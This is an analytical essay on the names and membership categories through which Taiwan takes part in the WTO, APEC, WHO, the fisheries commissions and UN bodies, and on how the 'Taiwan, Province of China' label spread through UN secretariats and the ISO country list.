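Accepting the name "Chinese Taipei" has not guaranteed Taiwan participation. Taiwan's criminal police have sought observer status at the general assembly of Interpol, the police cooperation body, since 2016. Yu-Jie Chen (2023), in *Breaking Through the Challenges of Taiwan's International Engagement*, notes that they asked to attend as "Chinese Taipei" and that Interpol's rules allow police bodies from outside the membership to observe. Interpol's secretary general still refused in 2022, on the ground that Taiwan is part of China. The bid failed because Beijing objected. Beijing seems to require the name before it will agree to Taiwan's participation, but using it makes little difference once Beijing has decided to refuse.

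### A customs territory with no "China" in its name

Taipei gave up least in the WTO, where its full name, "the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", does not contain the word "China" or "Chinese". The name lists the main island groups that Taipei governs. It describes the area where Taipei collects customs duties and could carry out trade rules, but does not specify who has sovereignty over it.

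Taipei chose the formula itself. The ROC was a founding party to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, but withdrew in 1950. On 1 January 1990 it applied to return as a customs territory, over Beijing's strong opposition (Qin 1992, *GATT Membership for Taiwan*). The PRC's own request to resume China's membership had been on hold since June 1989. SUNS (1990), a Geneva trade news service, noted that Taiwan's application did not identify the government behind it. Chen Li-an, the economics minister who signed it, wrote only of "my government" and its full control over the territory's external trade.

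The application waited for more than two years while diplomats consulted. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that they reached an agreement with China's cooperation, which an American official called "a consensus arrangement". On 29 September 1992 the chairman of the GATT Council, the Indian ambassador B. K. Zutshi, read out the terms. SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992) reported them the next day. Zutshi said that everyone acknowledged there was only one China. The Council would adopt the PRC's terms of entry before Taiwan's. Taiwan's delegates would have the same kind of representation as those of Hong Kong and Macau, which were then under British and Portuguese rule, and this would have no implications for sovereignty.

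Beijing thus got its one-China language from the chairman rather than from the name. It also got a short form, Chinese Taipei. GATT minutes from that November give the long name and add that it is "commonly referred to as" Chinese Taipei, and the WTO working party's report on Taiwan's application uses the short form throughout. Most people in Geneva see the short form, though Taiwan can use the long name on its letterhead.

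In July 2000, in the last stage of its WTO entry talks, Beijing tried once more to change the long name, asking members to classify Taiwan as a "Separate Customs Territory of China". Rita Hayes, the US deputy trade representative, refused. According to Kong, Beijing dropped the wording only when American opposition had made it impossible. Beijing wanted to join the WTO more than it wanted to add "of China", and it could not join without American agreement.

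Each side still reads the name in its own way. Kong explains that it allows Beijing to treat Taiwan as a customs territory of China, like Hong Kong or Macau. At the end of 2001, the Taipei Times reported that some Beijing officials went further and called the WTO an organisation of sovereign nations in which Taiwan was simply a customs territory within China. That was a poor description of the WTO, since Hong Kong had been a member in its own right from the beginning. Taipei stresses its rights as a member rather than the name. When Taiwan's WTO delegation complained about visas for a ministerial meeting in its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), it based its case on being "a full Member of the WTO".

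In *A New Era in Cross-Strait Relations?*, delivered in Washington in December 2001, Tsai Ing-wen, then the minister for mainland affairs, used most of the possible names in one sentence. She said that the Republic of China, which she would call "Taiwan" for convenience, would shortly join the WTO as the Separate Customs Territory.

Other governments have used the formula in their own dealings with Taiwan. New Zealand and Singapore each signed a trade agreement in 2013 with the Separate Customs Territory, under its full WTO name. Hsieh notes that investment agreements with Taiwan often refer to "authorities" where other agreements have "state", and are called "arrangements" instead of treaties.

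### What the categories allow

APEC, the WTO and the fisheries commissions each created their own membership category that does not require statehood, and the rights they give Taiwan differ greatly.

| Category | Example | Decisions | Binding duties | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | APEC | Consensus, no votes | None | No procedure |
| Separate customs territory | WTO | One vote, though members nearly always decide by consensus | Yes | Can sue any member, including the PRC |
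| Fishing entity | Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | Takes part in decisions | Yes | Binding arbitration |

APEC calls all its members "economies", including the United States and China, so the term does not single Taiwan out. The declaration that ministers adopted in Seoul in November 1991 opens with a list of the "representatives" of fifteen participants, which does not call them countries (APEC 1991). The list places Chinese Taipei under T, as the Olympic movement does, between Singapore and Thailand. For the same reason that it calls members "economies", APEC calls their presidents and prime ministers "economic leaders" and their gathering a "leaders' meeting" instead of a summit.

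South Korea, which chaired APEC that year, brokered the entry terms. Donald Tsang, then Hong Kong's director-general of trade, described the negotiations in a report of 28 August 1991, now in a British file, the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991). The Chinese, Taiwanese and Hong Kong delegations stayed in separate rooms of one Seoul hotel while Korean officials walked between them. Disagreements over Taiwan's name and the rank of its representatives delayed the talks. Taipei had offered several names that implied sovereignty, and the Koreans proposed "Chinese Taipei". Both governments accepted shortly before APEC's senior officials met.

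Beijing and Taipei never signed a common text. In October 1991 each signed its own memorandum with South Korea, according to the Taipei Times. Taipei's omits the one-China principle. Beijing's refers to it, but only with APEC "taking note of" it. Taiwan's foreign ministry says this wording means neither agreement nor acceptance, Taiwan News reported in 2026. Each government can therefore cite a genuine document that supports its position.

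Beijing can easily tolerate Taiwan's seat in APEC because members make only voluntary commitments, and no tribunal enforces them. The WTO, whose commitments are binding, opens membership to any state or customs territory with "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". As Han-Wei Liu explains in *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO* (2009), Taiwan chose a legal route that didn't require Beijing's sponsorship. Hong Kong had entered GATT in 1986 under a clause for dependent territories, which required Britain to sponsor it. Under the same clause, Taiwan would have needed Beijing as its sponsor. It applied instead under the article for governments acting on behalf of a customs territory. Liu, drawing on the American trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz, calls Taiwan the only customs territory ever admitted without a sponsoring state.

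Taiwan has the same WTO rights as any other member. It votes, sits on committees, and can take part in appointments. GPS Daily's *Taiwan lifts objections to Chinese judge at WTO* reports that in 2007 Taiwan objected to a Chinese candidate for the WTO's appeals body before giving way. Taiwan has also won cases against the European Union and Canada. Charnovitz (2006), in *Taiwan's WTO Membership and Its International Implications*, adds that membership gives Taipei standing to accuse Beijing of breaking the rules before an international tribunal. He argues that this brings some rule of law to relations between the two without changing their legal relationship.

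WTO rules have been weaker between China and Taiwan in practice than their text suggests. When they joined, either side could have used a clause that lets a new member refuse to apply the WTO agreement to another, but neither did. Kong suggests that Beijing may have been compromising with the other members, or may have wanted to attract Taiwanese business. But Beijing also held that its trade with Taiwan was an internal matter, and was wary of letting a Western-dominated body intervene between the two sides. Taiwan kept many barriers to mainland goods, some of which Liu thought could be challenged. A party to an agreement will hesitate to sue another that it regards as its own province, because suing would mean treating it as an equal.

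The seat also doesn't get Taiwan into the other bodies the WTO relies on. WTO food safety rules point members toward standards from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which is run jointly by the WHO and the UN's food agency and which Taiwan cannot join. Charnovitz regards this as a danger to the WTO itself, because the WTO expects Taiwan to follow standards that Taiwan cannot help write. He recommended that the WTO do more to help Taiwan.

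Fisheries negotiators had the hardest practical problem, because Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fishing fleets and a catch limit that left it out would have protected few tuna. A single sentence in the 1995 UN agreement on migratory fish stocks extends its rules to "other fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas. The drafters had Taiwan in mind but did not name it. Regional fisheries commissions then based forms of membership on the phrase.

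Under its 1993 treaty, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna was open only to states. Its members set up an Extended Commission beside the original one without changing the treaty. Taiwan joined the Extended Commission in 2002 as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan", with an equal vote. In practice, the Extended Commission makes the decisions, and they become those of the states-only commission unless that body decides otherwise. The PRC is not a member, which probably explains why the name could include the word "Taiwan".

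The PRC is a member of the commission that governs tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific, and Taiwan sits on it as "Chinese Taipei". The commission's convention of 2000 has an annex for fishing entities such as Taiwan. Taiwan could not sign the convention as a contracting party, so it agreed to be bound through a separate written instrument. It takes part in the commission's decisions and must obey them. Any dispute between a fishing entity and a state can go to binding arbitration. The annex applies only for the purposes of the convention, so that nobody can cite it as a precedent for anything else.

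This commission also inspects ships, which makes it unusually relevant to any regime that would have to inspect chip plants. Since 2006 its members have been able to board one another's fishing vessels on the high seas. The boarding procedures apply between a state and a fishing entity only if that state notifies the commission that it wants them to, so the members did not need to agree on Taiwan's status to inspect its vessels. A government that prefers not to have its inspectors deal with Taiwan's can choose not to notify the commission, and others can still inspect Taiwan's vessels.

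None of this helped Taiwan in the Indian Ocean, where the tuna commission belongs to the UN's food agency and has no category for fishing entities. Taiwan's fleet is large there too, but its officials attend as invited experts. Taiwan was about equally important to the fisheries in both oceans, but only the Indian Ocean commission was tied to the UN.

### Who enters first

Beijing has generally insisted that Taiwan must not join an organisation before the PRC does. In APEC, the existing members decided that China, Taiwan and Hong Kong should enter at the same time, according to the FCO Hong Kong Department file, and all three attended their first ministerial meeting in Seoul in November 1991. In GATT, Beijing insisted on entering first. Many members agreed in 1992 and some did not, according to SUNS, but the chairman's terms put the PRC's entry documents ahead of Taiwan's.

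The order made Taiwan's date of entry depend on the pace of Beijing's negotiations. SUNS's *China Accession Talks This Week* (1997) observed that the 1992 decision still applied, "though few mention it". Those negotiations were slow, partly because members demanded concessions from Beijing that they had not asked of others. Ministers meeting in Doha approved the PRC's membership on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the following day. The PRC became a member on 11 December, and Taiwan on 1 January 2002, twelve years after it applied.

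The sequence gave Beijing little practical power over Taiwan's terms, because the PRC was not yet a member and had no vote when the ministers approved Taiwan. The sequence's value was mostly symbolic. Nobody could say that the WTO had recognised Taiwan before settling who represented China, and Beijing could present Taiwan's entry as following from its own.

Beijing has relaxed the rule at least once. In 2009 Taiwan joined the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, an optional pact that opens public contracts to foreign bidders, although the PRC had not joined. WTO and China's *Taiwan's scorecard (nice GPA)* (2008), a post on a trade-law blog, called this major progress, since Beijing had earlier insisted on entering the WTO ahead of Taiwan "to save face". The procurement agreement mattered less than WTO membership, and the PRC was already in the WTO. The rule appears to apply more to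 first joining an institution than to every agreement made within it.

### Titles, flags and disclaimers

Even after Taiwan gets a seat, Beijing objects to anything that suggests Taiwan is a state. In the APEC talks, Beijing wanted to keep out all officials from Taiwan's foreign ministry. The Korean compromise barred only the foreign minister and vice foreign minister from leading the delegation, and officials at the level of director-general and below could attend and use their titles. Since APEC leaders' meetings began in 1993, Taiwan's president has sent an envoy instead of attending.

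The rank of Taiwan's envoy to APEC summits has varied with cross-Strait relations. In 2008, a few months after Ma Ying-jeou took office, Taipei sent former vice president Lien Chan, the most senior figure to have represented it at a summit. An official document released before the summit also referred to Ma as "President", which *WTO and China* described as the first use of the title since Taiwan joined. Beijing allowed both without any change to the 1991 memorandums.

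The same logic applies to flags and anthems. Taiwan's Olympic team uses a white banner with a plum blossom and the Olympic rings instead of the ROC flag, and a flag-raising song instead of the ROC anthem. APEC avoids singling out Taiwan by not using national flags or anthems for any member.

In the WTO, the argument has been over the name of Taiwan's office. Taiwan opened a "Permanent Mission" in Geneva, the usual term for a state's embassy to an international organisation. In November 2002 Beijing wrote to the mission about steel exports and addressed it as an economic and trade office. Taipei replied that it had no obligation to meet until Beijing used the proper title. Kong writes that China overcame its reluctance and that the talks went ahead that winter. Beijing was a new member that still had to establish a reputation for following the rules, and WTO members have a right to consult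 each other on trade measures.

In February 2003 the WTO's Director-General, Supachai Panitchpakdi, took up Beijing's side of the question. He met Taiwan's representative and made three demands, which Kong sets out. The mission should become an "office", as Hong Kong's and Macau's were. Its staff should stop using diplomatic titles and ranks. Taiwan should also keep out of WTO documents any wording that implied sovereignty, such as its country name or references to its central government. Supachai based these demands on the GATT Council's 1992 terms. Taipei refused, blamed pressure from Beijing, and still calls its office a permanent mission.

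Supachai had a reasonable textual case, because Taiwan had entered on terms that compared its representation with Hong Kong's. Taipei could answer that, under the same terms, a title had no significance for sovereignty and so could do no harm. The drafters of 1992 had adopted both sentences to secure agreement and left the tension between them unresolved.

A similar dispute kept Taiwan out of the procurement agreement for six years. Members must list the government bodies whose contracts they will open to foreigners, and the first annex covers "central government entities". Taiwan had finished negotiating by 2002, but Beijing objected to the titles of some of the bodies on Taiwan's list. A customs territory with ministries and a central government looks much like a country. *WTO and China* acknowledges that lawyers could argue that "central government" need not imply sovereignty, but suggests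 that most other people would think it does.

The parties settled the matter with a disclaimer that the names and terms in Taiwan's accession documents have no implications for sovereignty. Taiwan could then list its institutions under their own titles. The agreement's committee adopted the accession on 9 December 2008, and Taiwan became the forty-first party on 15 July 2009 (Lo 2011). Washington welcomed the accession, which Taiwan had promised when it joined the WTO (USTR, *Ambassador Ron Kirk Applauds Taiwan's Accession to the WTO Agreement*, 2009).

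Definitions can also accommodate Taiwan, and less conspicuously. The version of the procurement pact that members adopted in 2012, reprinted in the UK government's *Agreement on Government Procurement* (2019), specifies that "country" includes any separate customs territory that is a party. The WTO's founding agreement has a matching note, which adds that "national" refers to the customs territory when the member is one. These definitions let the drafters use ordinary words throughout the text and give Taiwan the duties of a country without calling it one.

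The GATT Council had used a disclaimer on sovereignty in 1992, so a lack of suitable wording did not cause the delay over procurement. Beijing let the accession through seven months after Ma took office in Taipei. Hsieh finds the same pattern in Taiwan's trade agreements. Beijing accepted those with New Zealand and Singapore under Ma, but has not tolerated new ones under his DPP successors. Hsieh concludes that Beijing has "no fixed position".

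## Pressure on secretariats and the spread of "Taiwan, Province of China"

In APEC and the WTO, Taiwan helped negotiate its own name. It has no seat in most UN bodies, so their permanent staff decide what to call it, and they often choose "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan holds only one intergovernmental seat under that name, but the name also appears in UN documents, shipping codes and the country menus of commercial websites.

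The UN General Assembly has never voted on the name "Taiwan, Province of China". Officials spread it through smaller acts that give governments no resolution to vote against, such as signing a memorandum with Beijing, issuing a legal opinion or filling in a row of a table.

### The WHO memorandum of 2005

WHO's agreement with Beijing is the best-documented example. The Director-General and China's health minister signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 May 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic led more governments to call for Taiwan's inclusion. Neither side has published the memorandum, but *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan’s Access* (Drun and Glaser, 2022) reprints a WHO staff instruction of 12 July 2005 on how to carry it out. Taiwan's foreign ministry helped fund the report, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but the instruction is WHO's own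 text.

A WHO technical unit that wanted to invite a Taiwanese expert to a meeting had to send the expert's name, employer and the reason for the invitation to a designated official at headquarters at least five weeks ahead. That official reviewed the request on policy grounds and could reject it. Otherwise, WHO sent it to China's mission in Geneva, which passed it to the health ministry in Beijing and had two weeks to reply. The unit could write to the expert only after Beijing agreed, with a copy to the Chinese mission.

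The virologist then attended in a personal capacity, wearing a badge that read "Taiwan, China". WHO could not invite Taiwanese experts who held the rank of director-general or above, and it had to try to invite experts from the mainland as well. It could not appoint Taiwanese experts to its advisory panels.

Under the instruction, staff could not write "Republic of China" or "Taiwan" even in the address on the envelope. Because "Taiwan, China" might discourage the expert from coming, they were to give only the name of the city and to fax the letter where possible.

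WHO staff had to show most other letters from Taiwan to the organization's lawyers before replying. They could not hold technical meetings that anyone could join unscreened, and directors had to check participant lists for Taiwanese names. In an acute health emergency in Taiwan, the Director-General could send staff only in consultation with the Chinese mission.

The evidence for this procedure is strong because Beijing has confirmed its outline. China's health minister publicly described the memorandum's main provisions a year later, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan supported to participating in WHO activities* (2006). When Taipei complained about the memorandum in 2020, China's foreign ministry replied that Taiwanese experts took part in WHO's technical work through "a smooth process", China Daily reported.

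The procedure's harm to public health is harder to establish. The Taipei Times reported that Martin McKee, a public health researcher, complained in The Lancet in 2006 that WHO had to clear all possible contacts with China's delegation at least five weeks before a meeting. That slightly overstates the rule, since staff could sound out experts informally and five weeks was the deadline for the internal request. Drun and Glaser regard it as proof that the mechanism failed that WHO only acknowledged receiving Taiwan's COVID-19 message of December 2019. Their case would be stronger if they had compared this with WHO's replies to member states that winter.

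Washington helped keep the memorandum secret. It had spent months negotiating a package, including the memorandum, that would connect Taiwan to the International Health Regulations. In May 2005 American diplomats heard that Taiwan might publish the text if it objected to the wording. They warned that publication could wreck the deal, according to a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, *TAIWAN DOES NOT PLAN TO RELEASE WHO-PRC MOU* (2005). Taiwan's vice foreign minister, Michael Kau, told them "we hate" the term "Taiwan, China", but said that his delegation had no copy and did not plan to publish one. The United States, the strongest critic of Beijing's terminology, was prepared to tolerate it in a confidential document in return for better access for Taiwan.

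### The staff instruction of 2010

On 14 September 2010 WHO told its staff that the correct term for Taiwan was still "the Taiwan Province of China". It did so even though Taiwan was by then attending the World Health Assembly as "Chinese Taipei", and WHO had asked Taiwan's health department to name a "Point of Contact in Taipei" for the health regulations.

A Taiwanese legislator, Kuan Bi-ling, released the confidential instruction in May 2011, and the Taipei Times reported that WHO had confirmed it as authentic. Staff had to list information about Taiwan under China, never separately as if it came from a state. If asked about WHO's arrangement with Beijing, they were to answer that there had been "no change in the status of Taiwan Province of China". The instruction also described WHO's contacts with Taipei on the health regulations as allowed by that arrangement.

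Drun and Glaser attribute the instruction to Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General. But Chiu (2011), Taiwan's health minister, said in a letter of protest to Chan that Anne Marie Worning, the executive director of Chan's office, had issued it. He argued that WHO had entered into a binding exchange of letters with his department and then changed the department's name without its knowledge or consent. A WHO spokesperson said that "Taiwan, China" was part of the health regulations, according to the Taipei Times' *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR* (2011). WHO was by then using three names: "Chinese Taipei" on the nameplate at the Assembly, "Taiwan, China" in answers to reporters, and "Taiwan Province of China" in its files.

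Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, protested loudly but still sent the delegation to Geneva. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Outrage over WHO memo kicks off Taiwan presidential race*, political experts said Ma was using the dispute to open his re-election campaign and would probably have stayed quiet a year earlier to keep the peace with Beijing.

Beijing's approval for Taiwan to attend the Assembly changed with Taiwan's elections, but WHO's internal rules did not. WHO signed the memorandum under a DPP president, Chen Shui-bian, and issued the 2010 instruction under Ma, when Taipei's relations with Beijing were unusually good. Ma's government obtained a better name for Taiwan at the Assembly, but not in WHO's internal documents.

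### UN legal opinions and the American objection of 2007

Secretariats that call Taiwan a province of China usually trace the practice to Resolution 2758 and to the UN lawyers who interpret it, most of whom work in the Office of Legal Affairs. The specialised agencies also have their own versions of the resolution, including those that WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted in 1972. WHO's version follows the wording of the UN's, and neither mentions Taiwan.

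In 2003 UN guards kept a Taiwanese representative out of the New York headquarters, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan explained that letting him in to speak would breach the UN's "One China" policy. Drun and Glaser believe this was the first time a Secretary-General had publicly mentioned such a policy, which the UN has never defined.

Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, went further in 2007, rejecting Taiwan's application for full membership in a letter stating that the UN regarded the island as part of the PRC "for all purposes". The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's status remains 'unsettled'* recounts that American diplomats visited the Office of Legal Affairs that summer, read out nine points from a non-paper and left it there. A non-paper is an unsigned document that puts a government's view in writing without the status of a formal note.

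In the nine points, the United States restated its position on Taiwan's status and on Resolution 2758, without claiming that Taiwan was independent. It pointed out that UN members had "agreed to disagree" on the subject for over 35 years, and urged the Secretariat not to take sides. The United States said it would publicly dissociate itself from the Secretariat's description of Taiwan as part of the PRC if the Secretariat kept using it.

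Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand also complained. According to a leaked cable that Drun and Glaser cite, Ban admitted he had gone too far and promised that the UN would stop using the phrase "Taiwan is a part of China".

The promise did not hold for long. The UN's legal yearbook for 2010 contains a memorandum on Taiwanese passports that again describes Taiwan as part of the PRC "for all purposes", this time adding "without any separate status". In January 2020 an American diplomat was still objecting to the lawyers' view that the UN must consider Taiwan a province of China. In November 2021 Xie Feng, a Chinese vice foreign minister, cited UN legal opinions as confirming Beijing's position.

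Drun and Glaser describe a marked shift over 15 years, from a vague one-China policy to Beijing's own position. Their evidence fits a slightly different account, in which the strong wording was already in use in 2007, five governments persuaded Ban to drop it, and UN lawyers returned to it once the complaint had faded. The published opinions leave little doubt about the lawyers' position, but they do not show that Beijing dictated it. The lawyers may simply have preferred to follow their own precedents.

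### Chinese officials and Chinese money

Critics often blame the number of PRC nationals in the UN system. The system employed more than 1,300 of them in 2019, and in early 2022 they headed three of the UN's 15 specialised agencies. These figures show only that Beijing had the opportunity to influence decisions. A 2018 remark to Chinese media by Wu Hongbo, a former UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, is more revealing. UN staff are supposed to be impartial, but Wu said that Chinese officials at the UN will "undoubtedly defend our country's interests" when China's sovereignty and security are at stake.

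Wu's old department includes the UN's statistics division, which maintains a list of country names that many other bodies copy. But Taiwan's label in the best-known copy dates from 1974, decades before Wu arrived.

The WHO evidence is also mixed. Beijing had nominated Chan, a PRC national, and a protest letter published by UNPO (2011), an association of unrepresented peoples, warned that the "province" label called her impartiality into question. But her South Korean predecessor, Lee Jong-wook, signed the 2005 memorandum, so Beijing evidently did not need a Chinese Director-General to get its terms.

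The most troubling case is at the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Drun and Glaser compared old and new copies of two ITU documents, from 2000 and 2014, and found that someone had changed "Taiwan" to "Taiwan, Province of China" years after publication. They blame the PRC and its representatives in their summary, but UN personnel in their detailed account. Someone with access to the ITU's website made at least one of the changes between 2015 and 2022, when the agency had a Chinese secretary-general, Houlin Zhao. The timing is grounds for suspicion, but the comparison doesn't prove who changed the text or why.

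The evidence on funding is the weakest. Drun and Glaser list "specialized funding schemes" among Beijing's sources of influence and report that UN agencies have signed more than 20 memoranda on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. They do not connect any payment to a decision about Taiwan's name. They also cite reports that Beijing reminded African governments of their debts while seeking signatures against Taiwan's participation in WHO, but that would be pressure on member states, not on secretariats. Money alone cannot explain the label, because the United States contributed more to the UN than China did throughout these disputes and did not get the wording it wanted.

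### Passports at the door

UN security staff apply the lawyers' view to visitors. In 2015 Taiwanese media began reporting that guards had turned people away from UN buildings for carrying Taiwanese passports. Some guards told visitors to come back with a PRC passport, which Taiwanese citizens cannot obtain, or with the travel permit that Beijing issues to Taiwanese visiting the mainland.

In June 2017 guards in Geneva barred a Taiwanese professor, Liuhuang Li-chuan, and a group of students from a public gallery. She said staff showed her internal guidelines that accepted a Taiwanese passport with Beijing's travel permit but not with a Taiwanese identity card. In October 2018 staff at the New York headquarters turned away a journalist who had both the passport and the permit.

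The yearbook memorandum makes it fairly certain that the rule exists, and the incidents suggest that guards apply it unevenly. The UN's public explanation is less convincing. In March 2023 a spokesperson said that only citizens of UN member states could enter, but Wu and Lin point out on Verfassungsblog that the UN has accepted passports from Kosovo, which is not a member.

### The vetting of other organisations' websites

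Non-governmental organisations often need a UN body's permission to attend its meetings. Member states usually decide whether to grant it, so Beijing can object through its own delegation without the secretariat's help. Some of its objections are recorded in the minutes, so the evidence is good.

In 2020 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, applied for observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization. The Chinese delegation objected that Wikipedia's content on Taiwan violated the one-China principle. The foundation explained that volunteers write Wikipedia without its direction. Beijing blocked the application, and did so again in 2021.

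Other groups have changed their publications to keep their access. In December 2021 Beijing objected to five organisations that wanted to attend a conference on the treaty for the physical protection of nuclear material. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which then removed the ROC flag from its web page on Taiwan, along with a passage about the loss of the mainland to the Communists. Another was the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, which changed "China" to "Mainland China" wherever it appeared beside Taiwan in a two-year-old report on fishing. Drun and Glaser show the pages before and after. Their explanation for the changes rests on a private interview, but the timing supports it.

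Most of these groups care little about Taiwan's status and would lose a lot by missing a conference, so they give in quickly. A compute agreement that let any party veto observers would have the same problem, because many specialists in verifying such agreements work for groups like these.

Pressure can also pass from one private body to another. In 2020 BirdLife International, a conservation group based in Britain, asked its Taiwanese partner to sign a commitment not to advocate the legitimacy of the Republic of China or Taiwan's independence. The partner said BirdLife had ended the relationship, CNN reported.

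### From a UN table to a web form

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has done more than any UN body to spread the name. ISO is a private, Geneva-based association of national standards bodies. Its standard ISO 3166 gives every country or territory a name, two- and three-letter codes and a number, and has listed Taiwan as "Taiwan, Province of China" since 1974.

The Geneva Court of Justice's *ACJC/370/2009* (2009) describes rules that require ISO to take the names from two UN publications rather than choose them itself. One is a terminology list of the UN's member states, and the other is the UN statistics division's table of codes for countries and areas. Taiwan is not a UN member, so its name comes from the table. ISO changes a name mainly when UN headquarters tells it to.

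Software companies then load the ISO list into their databases, and web form designers take their country menus from those databases. A conference organiser in Brazil or Norway can therefore ask Taiwanese guests to register as residents of a Chinese province without having considered the question. Chng (2025), in *Which organizations can change the ISO short name of Taiwan*, addressed a petition to the 15 organisations that maintain the standard, including the French and American standards bodies. According to Chng, many companies correct the label promptly after a complaint, which suggests that they had copied it without any political purpose.

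The codes are more favourable to Taiwan than the name. Taiwan has TW, TWN and 158, while China has CN, CHN and 156, so software that reads only the codes treats Taiwan and China as separate places. Hong Kong also has its own codes, so Beijing can accept separate codes for Taiwan without conceding anything about sovereignty.

The UN's codes for ports and other trade locations also use the "province" label. Thinking Taiwan's *It's Time to Rectify Taiwan's Country Codes* says that companies waste hours explaining to suppliers that restrictions on China do not apply to Taiwan. That confusion would matter in a register of AI chips, since American export controls treat Taiwan and China very differently. A register built on standard trade data would inherit separate codes for the two, along with Beijing's preferred name for Taiwan.

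### Taiwan's lawsuit against ISO

Because ISO is a private association under Swiss law, Taiwan could try to sue it. On 20 July 2007, Taiwan asked a court in Geneva to protect its name under the articles of the Swiss civil code that protect a person's name. It wanted ISO to replace "Taiwan, Province of China" with "Republic of China (Taiwan)". ISO replied that the court had no jurisdiction and that Taiwan, as an unrecognised state, could not sue.

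The first court let the case go ahead in September 2008, but the Geneva Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2009. The judges reasoned that the ISO list is so widely used that changing Taiwan's name on it would amount to a form of recognition. They said this would break with Switzerland's one-China policy, which only the federal government can change. They also held that Taiwan could not sue as a state while Switzerland regarded it as part of China.

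Taiwan appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and lost by three votes to two, according to the Taipei Times. In its ruling, *5A_329/2009* (2010), the court held that Taiwan can sue in Swiss courts because it has a territory, a population and an independent government, which make it a state whether or not Switzerland recognises it. But the court dismissed the case because it thought the real purpose was political recognition, which is not a matter for civil courts. As evidence, it quoted Taiwan's own claim, which said Taiwan was fighting politically for international recognition as an independent democracy.

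Taiwan's foreign ministry stressed the favourable half of the ruling, as did the headline of Taiwan Today's *Swiss court backs Taiwan’s ISO stance*. But ISO kept the label, and Switzerland's highest court never considered whether it violated Taiwan's right to its name. Taiwan had made its case easier to reject by asking for the formal name of a state and by describing the case as a political struggle. A request for plain "Taiwan" might have looked more like an ordinary dispute about a name. Even that could have failed, because the Geneva court objected to any name implying that Taiwan was more than a province.

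### "We follow UN usage"

Organisations that use the label usually defend it by saying that they follow the UN and take no position themselves. According to the Taipei Times, ISO officials said in 2007 that they had not coined the name and were following a UN policy from 1974. When the Hong Kong news site HKFP asked the environmental charity WWF why its maps showed Taiwan as part of China, WWF said that it used UN maps and that these implied no opinion about the legal status of any territory.

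A rule to copy an outside list has some merit. An organisation that publishes a table of 200 places cannot investigate every territorial dispute, and the rule protects it from lobbying by all sides.

The defence that a name follows UN usage is weaker when the UN's own staff make it. Members have never voted on that usage for Taiwan. It consists of earlier decisions by other UN staff and legal opinions about a resolution that does not mention the island. Calling Taiwan a province of China is also a position on its status, as Washington argued in 2007, and a disclaimer beneath the table leaves the name in place. Secretariats can choose a name that leaves sovereignty open, as the WTO's staff do with "Chinese Taipei".

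HKFP's survey of 50 large non-profit organisations in Europe and North America suggests that some private groups also have a more practical motive. Of the 21 that worked on the environment, 12 had published maps or reports between 2018 and 2023 that included Taiwan in China, and three treated it as separate. Nine of the 12 had an office in mainland China, where foreign charities need official approval for their yearly plans. Human rights, civic and press freedom groups, which have never been able to work there, were the most likely to include Taiwan in their reports. The sample is small, but all these groups had access to the same UN maps. One charity, Solidaridad, said it had coloured Taiwan as part of China at the request of its Chinese colleagues, to comply with Chinese regulations.

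A determined objection can change a label. The Global Covenant of Mayors for Climate and Energy, an EU-linked network, had begun to list six Taiwanese member cities as part of China. Their mayors protested in an open letter, and Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said that EU officials had stepped in to help. In September 2020 the covenant listed the cities under "Chinese Taipei" instead. Wu accepted the compromise because it at least did not place them under another country. Beijing objected that cities in "the Taiwan region" should be listed as Chinese, but the covenant did not depend on Beijing's consent.

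ISO has faced no comparable pressure from its main members. In 2022, Drun and Glaser urged the United States and its allies to press ISO for a change. The standard still listed "Taiwan, Province of China" in June 2025, when Chng's petition went out.

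## What a host government can impose

Taiwan's seats in the WTO and APEC do not depend on a yearly invitation from Beijing, but both organisations hold their main meetings in a different member's territory each time. The host issues the visas, sends the invitations and controls the border. In 2026 both hosts were difficult for Taiwan. It stayed away from the WTO meeting in Cameroon and attended the APEC meeting in China.

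### The visa papers for Yaoundé

The WTO's highest decision-making body, the Ministerial Conference, held its 14th session in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 29 March 2026. Taiwan planned to send a delegation led by its chief trade negotiator, Yang Jen-ni.

The *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026), from Taiwan's WTO delegation, describes its dispute with Cameroon, the conference host. Taiwan first asked Cameroon's mission in Geneva for a meeting about logistics in November 2024, sixteen months before the conference, but made no progress through 2025. On 21 February 2026 Cameroon approved the delegates' pre-enrolment but entered their nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China", the name in the ISO country list. The two ambassadors first met on 5 March, after WTO staff intervened, and Taiwan suggested several solutions based on the practice of earlier conferences.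 It then sent two formal letters and set a deadline of 16 March. The WTO's Director-General suggested waiting until the 18th. Taiwan waited one more day, then announced on the morning of 20 March that it would not attend.

At 7:18 that evening Cameroon emailed a visa exemption, dated the day before, that would have let the delegates stay for 30 days. The document misspelled several names and gave every delegate the title "Ms." except the head of the mission, who was "Dr.", although ten of the eighteen were men. Taiwan kept to its decision, explaining that the document had come too late to rearrange the journey and that it doubted border officers would accept papers with such errors.

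Taiwan did not list the "province" label among the faults of this last document. Cameroon may therefore have conceded that point, or at least found a way around it, before the conference began. The document's date suggests that Cameroonian officials decided this before Taiwan withdrew, but they did not tell Taiwan in time.

### Why Taipei refused and what Beijing said

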